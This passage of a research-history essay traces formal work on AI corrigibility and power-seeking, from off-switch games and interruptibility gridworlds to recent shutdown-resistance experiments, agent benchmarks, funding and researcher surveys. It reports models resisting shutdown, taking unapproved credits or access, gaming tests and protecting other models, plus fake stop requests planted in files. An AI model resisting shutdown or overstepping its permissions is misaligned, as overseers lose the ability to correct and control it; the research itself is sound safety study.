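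An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could build a house when given the plan but not when it had to infer the plan. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant with its own reward may gain by doing the job itself and stopping the human from working.

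Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from DeepMind's AlphaZero then uses those predictions to choose an action. Training also required a simulated human. To create one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions and combined a program that imitated them with a planner, because the imitating program alone built too slowly and the planner alone built faster than people do.

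| Assistant | Blocks the simulated human placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built | Real people's rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant broke others.

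Laidlaw and colleagues implement the formal model with one large change. They fix the human's policy and train the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, rather than looking for the best pair of policies, so the method doesn't depend on a private code that real users wouldn't know. The game has no off switch, so the experiment doesn't test whether such an assistant would let a person switch it off. It also doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF (training on human feedback). Laidlaw and colleagues left out that comparison because raters would have had to judge single moves, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.

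An older method, attainable utility preservation, shares its central quantity with the power-seeking theorems. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to penalize an agent for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. For each of several auxiliary reward functions chosen by the designers, the agent compares the value it could obtain after an action with the value it could obtain after doing nothing, and it loses reward in proportion to the difference. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty discourages both gathering power and breaking things. POWER, the measure used in the theorems, averages the same kind of attainable value over many reward functions. In SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, a single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough to prevent many side effects. Turner developed the penalty and the theorems over the same period,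 so the penalty is not an application of the finished theory.

### Testing predictions in small worlds

Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions need not distort what Q-learning learns, but that Sarsa must be modified to avoid the distortion. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this difference holds in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace the table of estimates. Orseau was on the team, all of whom worked at DeepMind.

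In "AI Safety Gridworlds", an agent walks along a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One square has a 50% chance of holding the agent until the episode ends. A longer route passes a button that disables this interruption. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of its own behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored it, as the theory predicted.

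The prediction held only after a small change to the code. When an interruption overrode Rainbow's move, the program had to record the move the agent was forced to make, not the one it had chosen. Otherwise the agent would have attributed the delay to its own choice.

Another of the grids shows a drawback of the same property, since an algorithm that disregards interruptions can also disregard its own unreliability. An agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5, but 90% of its moves are then random and it struggles to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it values each action as if it could follow the best policy afterwards. A version with Sarsa's update rule learned to walk past the whisky.

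Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt the grids as text for language models. On the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum, but −1.6 on the visible reward. In its transcripts, the model mistook the letter I, which marks the interruption square, for an object to pick up. It moved onto the square, was held there, and concluded that it had collected the item. The prompts did not describe the goal, so some confusion was likely. But a good score on this grid does not establish that a model is safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense.

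Tests of power-seeking have followed the mathematics less closely. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 text adventure games with labels for the consequences of each choice. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark's measure of power as the sum of an agent's physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically. But they measured what an agent had acquired, whereas POWER measures what it could achieve. To test the theorems, they would also have had to hold one game fixed and vary the reward function.

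Newer benchmarks put language models in charge of computers. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models routine jobs on a Linux machine and used other language models to judge whether the seven took more access or resources than the job required. After correction for the judges' errors, each model's rate of doing so was between 0 and about 5%. Gaming the tests was a bigger problem.

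The low rate is weak evidence against instrumental convergence. Azarm and colleagues count an action only if it goes beyond what the task needs, whereas an agent in the theorems seeks power because that is the best way to achieve its goal. An administrator that has a short job and enough access to do it has little to gain from more access.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to a test because it varied how useful a shortcut was. In one of its seven tasks, an agent must keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall and can take credits from another team without the required approval. Ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases.

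| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are the most informative because permission is the same in both and only the shortcut's usefulness differs. They suggest that the models used the shortcut as a means to an end. In most cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed from transcripts, the agent had tried the official route first.

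### Asking language models to stop

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research published the best-known shutdown test in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

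When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simple explanation. They argued that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down, and had not been told clearly which took priority. In a similar environment, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that shutdown took precedence and explained which command to run. All three complied every time, even when the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced. They also complied every time when the request came after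 they had finished the problems. A strong drive to survive should have led the models to resist in both cases.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model whose behavior was hardest to change. But the two groups partly agree. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' published paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, also points to the task rather than survival as the cause.

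One set of maths problems is a narrow basis for conclusions about shutdown, so Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, devised a way to turn any recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test (*ShutdownMod*, 2026). They cut the recording at some point, insert a request to stop, and see how a model responds. The model can check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

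In 63,000 trials, seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results and those from earlier runs in which the models could not check a signature. The last column gives results for fake requests that the researchers hid in files the agent read, so a lower number is better there.

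| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Fake requests that stopped it, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the check, a refusal is hard to interpret. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests to stop but was very hard to fool, while Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, no matter who asked. The formal models of Soares and colleagues and of Thornley leave this problem out, because the agent never has to judge whether a press of the button is genuine.

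However, doubt about the request does not explain every refusal, since 61% of refusals in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature. The test also begins only when the request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would pass.

### Did any theorem predict these results?

Biyani and colleagues cite nearly all the main results, from Soares and colleagues to Thornley, as reasons to expect resistance. None of the theorems predicts how often a language model will resist, and most don't describe the situation in these tests. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem is about an agent that people interrupt while it is learning, but these models had finished training. Turner and colleagues compare what is optimal for many reward functions, but in these tests the researchers gave each model its task.

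That difference affects what the experiments can show. Tarsney and the other theorists ask what can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown. If we know that a model is trying to finish some maths problems, we can see why shutdown would get in the way without counting possible goals.

Thornley's first theorem, in which an agent that prefers to keep running interferes with the shutdown button, fits the experiments best. The three models that usually resisted behaved roughly as the theorem describes, but it does not predict which models will have that preference. The way these three behaved after clearer instructions fits Thorstad's objection that a request can change what an agent prefers.

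Omohundro's informal argument anticipated the basic pattern, since his chess robot would resist being unplugged without any separate wish to survive. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task is therefore a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. It is still unclear whether models would reason the same way about goals that nobody gave them, or when an instruction clearly forbids resisting shutdown. The shutdown tests give little evidence on the first question and mostly reassuring evidence on the second.

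Some details in *ShutdownMod* support the task explanation. Biyani and colleagues tried six reasons for stopping, and "the task has been cancelled", which leaves a model nothing to finish, produced the least non-compliance in all three settings. In the developer sessions, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. On the first set of coding tasks, non-compliance also rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, as more models replied that they were nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, though, the most common reason models gave for not complying was that the request looked suspicious.

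It is less clear that training on task completion produces the behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think from successive points in its training. The last stage of training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Each version answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judged whether the answers expressed instrumental reasoning.

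| Point in training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation of example answers | 25% |
| After training on preferences | 38% |
| Step 200 of training on checkable answers | 46% |
| End of training | 12% |

The final figure was not the highest, as it should have been if rewarding success steadily strengthened instrumental reasoning. The early rise from 38% to 46% is doubtful, because it amounts to only six prompts and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak. The later fall is larger, and a bigger model in the same family also ended below its starting point. But the model was only giving written answers to described scenarios, and had no shutdown script to tamper with.

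A third explanation is that models copy people. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California experiments in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might be following patterns in human data, where people protect relatives and even strangers. Protecting another model doesn't obviously help with a task, so neither the theorems nor a drive to finish it gives a reason to expect this behavior.

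Later papers have also cited the theorems for more than they prove. Azarm and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues for the claim that capable systems will "naturally seek power" to accomplish any goal, but the theorems cover only optimal policies for most reward functions, in certain environments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticizes research on AI scheming, argues that convergence occurs because gathering power, even at human expense, maximizes return averaged over all possible reward functions. This is close to the definition of POWER, but it does not explain why an agent with one particular goal would seek it. Turner and colleagues also left harm to other agents as a conjecture.

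### Did human-feedback training come from CIRL?

If RLHF descended from CIRL, the formal work would have shaped nearly every modern chatbot. The two are similar in that a machine uses a person's behavior to learn a reward function it can't observe. CIRL also appeared first, in 2016. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version of RLHF that later work built on.

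Their method runs three processes at once. An agent acts in a video game or robot simulator and tries to maximize a predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network adjusts its reward predictions to fit those choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 is:

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is about 73%. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

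Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. All of these papers came before CIRL. Christiano and colleagues describe their own contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep learning. Near the end of their survey of related work, they write that the method "could also be seen" as a special case of CIRL in which the human can act only by stating preferences. This remark relates the method to CIRL after the fact and does not credit CIRL with any part of the design.

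Other researchers at the time traced the work to the same origins. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, presents it as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep learning. Leike, Martic and Shane Legg, three of the six who wrote the 2017 paper, also worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds* later that year, which lists CIRL and learning from human preferences as separate frameworks with a feature in common.

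The methods also treat the person differently. In CIRL, the human tries to teach the robot, whereas Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who didn't need to understand the algorithm. Their formula treats each choice as a noisy report of which clip is better. The agent then maximizes the predicted reward and has no reason to ask a question or wait for permission. This is partly why Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing RLHF with assistance games.

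The two lines of work share a motive. Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an article by Russell when they raise the worry that a system's objectives may not match people's values. This worry therefore helped motivate RLHF, but the technique came from an existing line of machine learning research.

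## How did the ideas travel between nonprofits, forums and universities?

Reference lists only partly record how these ideas spread. The CIRL paper cites nothing by MIRI, but Stuart Russell, one of its authors, had won a grant with MIRI to study corrigibility before the paper appeared. Proposals, talk schedules, author lists and acknowledgements show contacts that citations miss, but rarely who suggested what.

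### A joint proposal on corrigibility

Russell and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who had joined MIRI in March 2015, wrote the proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. They asked for $200,000 over two years, including $135,000 for a postdoctoral researcher. The center granted $75,000, according to MIRI's *February 2016 Newsletter* (2016).

The proposal already contains the main idea of the off-switch game, that an agent unsure of a person's utility might accept shutdown because the person's pressing the button is evidence about that utility. Russell and LaVictoire planned to prove or refute this in two models. One treats the person as part of the environment, and the other treats the person and the agent as players in a game.

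The joint proposal took the problem of corrigibility and its definition from MIRI's January 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. It then tried an approach they had set aside, uncertainty about utility, which they doubted would lead to a general understanding of the problem. The proposal doesn't record whose idea it was to try this. It describes Russell's work on value alignment as a separate project, with money from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA. Both also funded the CIRL paper, which suggests that CIRL came from that project and that the off-switch game applied CIRL to MIRI's problem.

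Russell and LaVictoire wanted to study much more than the off-switch game covers. They planned to model agents as physical parts of the world, so that they could analyse an automated scientist that shuts down on request but leaves its sub-agents running the laboratories. They also wanted the agent to check that a command came from its authorized operator and that nobody was coercing the operator. Biyani and colleagues took up part of this second problem a decade later by giving language models a digital signature to check.

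### The 2016 colloquium

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were in close contact in spring 2016. Ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford in May for a week-long workshop on controlling AI, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016* (2016). On 27 May the two organizations opened a 22-day series of talks and workshops at MIRI's office in Berkeley. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* page lists speakers from universities, companies and nonprofits. More than 50 participants from 25 institutions attended, with about 15 present on an average day, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016).

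Russell gave the opening talk, which covered CIRL. On 8 June his student Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented the work that became the off-switch game. Near the start of his slides, titled *The Off Switch*, he quotes all four parts of MIRI's definition of corrigibility. He then rejects utility indifference because an indifferent agent has no incentive to preserve people's ability to shut it down.

To make the definition usable in a model, he reduced it to a comparison of three options. The robot can act and leave its switch working, act after disabling the switch, or shut itself down. He calls it corrigible if the first option is worth at least as much as the second, and functional if the first is worth at least as much as the third. Suppose acting is worth R_a, shutdown is worth R_sd, and the human presses the switch with a fixed probability P. Leaving the switch alone is then worth:

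P × R_sd + (1 − P) × R_a

The value of leaving the switch alone is a weighted average of the values of acting and shutting down, so it is lower than the better of the two unless they are equal. If acting is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2 and P is 0.1, leaving the switch alone is worth 9.2, which is less than 10, so the robot disables the switch. The slides conclude that almost any fixed reward makes the robot either useless or dangerous, and propose CIRL as the alternative. Like the published game, the comparison leaves out most of the definition he had quoted.

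MIRI reported in its recap that the two Berkeley talks attracted a lot of interest. Participants discussed corrigibility as a question about the value of information, which is how the published paper explains its theorem. Jan Leike, then at FHI, and Tom Everitt, of the Australian National University, led work on the theory of CIRL. Everitt, Armstrong and others also helped develop test environments for topics including interruptibility. Leike and Everitt were later among the DeepMind researchers who built *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which has its own interruptibility test. The recap predates *Gridworlds*, so it can't establish whether the earlier work led to it.

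MIRI was also moving towards mainstream machine learning. In her talk, Jessica Taylor presented a new MIRI agenda for systems built with methods similar to those then in use, and participants discussed it at length. A few months later, MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced that data scientist Ryan Carey was joining its machine learning team.

### Who paid for CHAI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its founding grant on 29 August 2016, ten weeks after the colloquium ended. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker concerned with global catastrophic risks, had awarded it $5,555,550 over five years. Besides Russell, two members of the founding team, Bart Selman of Cornell and Michael Wellman of Michigan, had spoken at the colloquium.

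According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, Russell already had money for his own research but would not have announced a new center without substantial extra funding. He estimated that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later. Open Philanthropy hoped that a center at a major university would attract more researchers and establish safety as part of machine learning. It also considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It gave a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

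Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite what it called "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had found the work hard to evaluate, so it arranged reviews of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. The larger of the two grants went to people whose work other academics could assess more easily, though the grants had different purposes.

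Some funding connected universities and nonprofits. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, received $705,000 for its work with CHAI, partly to pay machine learning researchers it had hired. According to Open Philanthropy, the grant's investigator was Daniel Dewey, whose 2011 paper on value learning had anticipated part of CIRL. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers through its 2015 AI Safety Grant Program, which it describes as the first peer-reviewed grants programme for AI safety.

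The table collects the main grants, including CHAI's renewal, which comes from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

| Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Russell and his students | About $340,000 |
| DARPA | Russell and his students | About $280,000 |
| Leverhulme Trust | Russell and his students | About $1.5 million over 10 years |
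| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | Russell and MIRI | $75,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 over 5 years |
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | BERI, for work with CHAI | $705,000 over 2 years |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 over 5 years |

### Researchers who changed settings

Stuart Armstrong took one idea from Oxford through MIRI to a machine learning conference. He proposed utility indifference in 2010 at FHI, an Oxford University institute, and helped MIRI apply it to the shutdown problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which he wrote with Orseau, cites the papers from both efforts as earlier attempts at the problem. It lists FHI and MIRI as Armstrong's affiliations and thanks people at FHI, MIRI and DeepMind. Armstrong and Orseau kept working together. ML Anthology's page for Armstrong lists three of his machine learning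 papers, two of them with Orseau. The second of these, from 2020, was also written with Leike and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

Andrew Critch, who had a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, spoke at the colloquium as a MIRI researcher about programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. He then took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI and BERI. MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported that he had become CHAI's first research scientist and still planned to advise MIRI. He later co-wrote the power-seeking paper with Alexander Turner. By December 2023, he worked at CHAI part-time and spent most of his time running the company Encultured AI, according to SCAI's conference biography, *Andrew Critch* (2023).

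Ryan Carey wrote the reply to the off-switch game at MIRI before going to Oxford. There he returned to MIRI's wider idea of corrigibility in *Human Control*, which he wrote with Everitt, who had moved to DeepMind.

Turner presented his research in forum posts while a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Two professors there, Alan Fern and Tom Dietterich, had spoken at the colloquium, and Fern had worked on the assistant model that preceded CIRL. Turner's co-authors also connected him to Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell worked with him on attainable utility preservation, and Critch and Rohin Shah worked on the power-seeking paper.

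Turner said on AXRP that in 2019 he could not formally explain why attainable utility preservation worked with randomly generated goals. He said he wrote the power-seeking paper to find out what about the structure of the world made it work, which suggests that he did not simply set out to formalize Omohundro's ideas.

Shah and Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, both did doctorates at CHAI while explaining the field to a wider audience. Shah wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarized new papers and posts, and argued about coherence theorems on the forums. Filan had already worked with Everitt and Marcus Hutter in Australia on a paper about self-modifying agents. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s June 2016 Newsletter* (2016) traces that paper to one of the workshops MIRI supported. Interviewing Hadfield-Menell on AXRP, Filan said that their long conversations early in his doctorate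 had shaped his view of research on existential risk, an influence that author lists and citations would not record.

Elliott Thornley came from academic philosophy, first at Oxford and then at MIT, but posted drafts on forums where AI researchers could criticize them. Shah, for example, objected to Thornley's post on coherence theorems. Thornley also moved from theorems to experiments, co-authoring both the first DReST tests and *ShutdownMod*.

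Sven Neth's criticism of the off-switch game followed a similar route. Neth, a philosopher, thought the theorem's assumptions were too strong. He presented his criticism in Pacific Grove, California, at the seventh annual workshop of CHAI, whose founders had proved the theorem. He thanks the audience there, as well as Filan, Thorstad and two anonymous referees.

### What each setting rewarded

MIRI's researchers could choose a problem because they thought it would matter for machines that didn't yet exist. Soares and colleagues wrote that failure to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to abandon a project, and they published a paper whose main proposals all failed. They didn't expect to attach their shutdown button to a real agent. In 2015 MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which Jesse Galef described on its blog as "devoted solely to technical research on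 the superintelligence alignment challenge". Contributors could take the importance of the challenge for granted.

Orseau and Armstrong wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents" for a machine learning conference, so it had to interest people who might not share the concern about superintelligence. The paper begins with badly designed rewards, including the case of a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and then introduces a warehouse robot. It mentions superintelligence only at the end of the introduction, as a concern that "some people" have expressed. This approach made the problem concrete enough to prove results about standard algorithms, but it also made interruption look more like a source of biased training data than a struggle for control. Journalists still wrote about the concern over superintelligence, in coverage that MIRI's newsletter called "often hyperbolic".

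University researchers also needed places to publish. Hadfield-Menell has said that some of the motivation for CIRL would not have passed peer review in 2015. In 2016 he helped organize a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, co-sponsored it. According to CSER's page *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the workshop featured 29 papers on AI safety and was one of a series that gave researchers a place to publish such work.

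Forum discussion sometimes shaped the mathematics directly. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted histories can bias a learner, and they cite a post on MIRI's forum as their example. El Mhamdi and colleagues later had to prove that their own method avoided this problem. Carey and Everitt based one of their theorems on a conjecture Michael Dennis made in a forum comment.

Researchers outside universities also replied to academic papers. When MIRI announced Carey's reply to the off-switch game, it assessed CIRL against the four conditions it had set for corrigibility. The shared definitions made it easier to see that Carey disputed the theorem's assumptions, not its proof.

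Papers tend to omit their authors' doubts and later changes of mind. In 2023, Turner added a warning about the power-seeking results to his forum post, where readers of the conference paper might never see it. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that building current systems as assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because present methods can't track uncertainty about goals well enough. He valued the games mainly as a tool for analysis.

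Summaries for the public can lose more detail. *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell by the research funding programme AI2050, describes the idea that a task-driven AI would disable its off switch as "long hypothesized in the AI literature" and credits the off-switch paper with proving it. But the paper's main theorem gives conditions under which a robot would leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Omohundro for the older hypothesis.

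## Did peer-reviewed results change machine-learning researchers' views of AI risk?

Machine learning researchers took arguments about AI risk more seriously in 2022 than in 2016, and many of the formal papers came out in between. That timing alone doesn't show that the papers caused the change. Better evidence would be researchers outside the safety community who credit a theorem with helping change their minds, or who use the ideas in their own teaching and research. Hardly any are on record as crediting a theorem, and the most prominent uses of the ideas come from people who helped write the papers.

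### Opinion before and after the papers

Many experts were worried about AI risk before much formal work on it existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 whose respondents saw about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

The best record of later opinion is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 of authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML. CIRL, the off-switch game and the power-seeking theorems had not yet appeared at a conference, so the results can serve as a baseline. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated nearly all the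 questions with authors from the same conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a further repeat in October 2023 with authors from six venues.

One group of questions quotes Russell's argument that a machine's utility function may not match human values, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and acquire resources "to succeed in its assigned task". Respondents say whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is. Russell made the argument in prose in 2014, and it is essentially Omohundro's.

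| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Work on it today is more valuable than work on other problems | 8% | 27% | – |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |
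| Median chance that advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Nearly all the change came between 2016 and 2022, when the share who called Russell's problem at least very important rose by 19 points. Even if only 100 people had answered that question each year, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 points. However, one of the answers is labeled "important" in the published 2016 results but "very important" in the later surveys, so a change of wording could explain some of the rise.

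Researchers became more sympathetic to the argument, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. In 2022, 40% of respondents still thought that working on Russell's problem was less valuable than working on other problems, down from 63% in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, with many reworded questions, in which the median was 2%.

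The rise in support for safety research is also hard to attribute to these papers, because the surveys define safety research broadly. Their examples include making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how to spread the benefits of AI, and a researcher could want more of both without having heard of instrumental convergence.

The later respondents were also mostly different people. In a fast-growing field, the average opinion can shift as newcomers join, even if nobody changes their mind. AI Impacts tried to allow for this in 2022 by contacting everyone who had completed an earlier survey, but its summary does not report their results separately.

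Worried researchers may be more likely to reply to such surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this matters little, because the invitations did not mention risk and about 95% of those who answered a question in 2023 reached the end of the survey. People who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for human extinction or a similar outcome. This suggests that researchers can arrive at that figure without reading the literature, although Grace and colleagues note that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers.

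The 2023 survey also asked respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043, including a tendency to "take actions to attain power." That was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. By comparison, about 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. NeurIPS, one of the six venues, had published Turner and colleagues' power-seeking paper two years earlier. Without an earlier answer to compare, it is unclear whether the paper raised the median, but it hadn't persuaded most of the field.

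### How many researchers know the arguments?

A theorem can't change the mind of someone who has never come across it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. He found that 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Among academics it was 70%. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but this is the share who knew it "well" or "a fair amount".)

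In the same survey, 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses, so researchers miss many specialized ideas outside their own area. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Many of them must have accepted something like Omohundro's conclusion without knowing the term the formal papers use for it.

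Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but worry could easily lead to familiarity instead, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. About 9% of his respondents were safety researchers. If all of them knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, they would make up more than 40% of the respondents who did.

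He also ran a small experiment. Each participant rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages and rated the statements again. None of the passages contained a theorem. Russell wrote one, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner each wrote a warning, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants liked Russell's passage best, but no passage clearly changed opinions. Only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

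The strongest hint that formal work might persuade researchers comes from Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI researchers about AI risk. According to Field's summary, machine learning researchers preferred material that was written by other machine learning researchers and was more technical and less philosophical. The university papers fit that description much better than Bostrom's book does, but a preference for such material is weak evidence that it would change researchers' minds.

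More recent interviews suggest that leading researchers worry most often about concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view, which the main theorems on shutdown and power-seeking do not cover. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

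### Who took up the ideas?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was an influential research agenda. They used an imaginary cleaning robot to present five problems, including reward hacking and harmful side effects, and mentioned CIRL as one possible approach. They also wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which made the subject easier for ordinary machine learning researchers to take up. But the agenda was a preprint that listed open problems instead of proving anything, so its success is little evidence that peer review or formal proofs changed researchers' views. Some of the six, such as Paul Christiano, were already part of the safety community.

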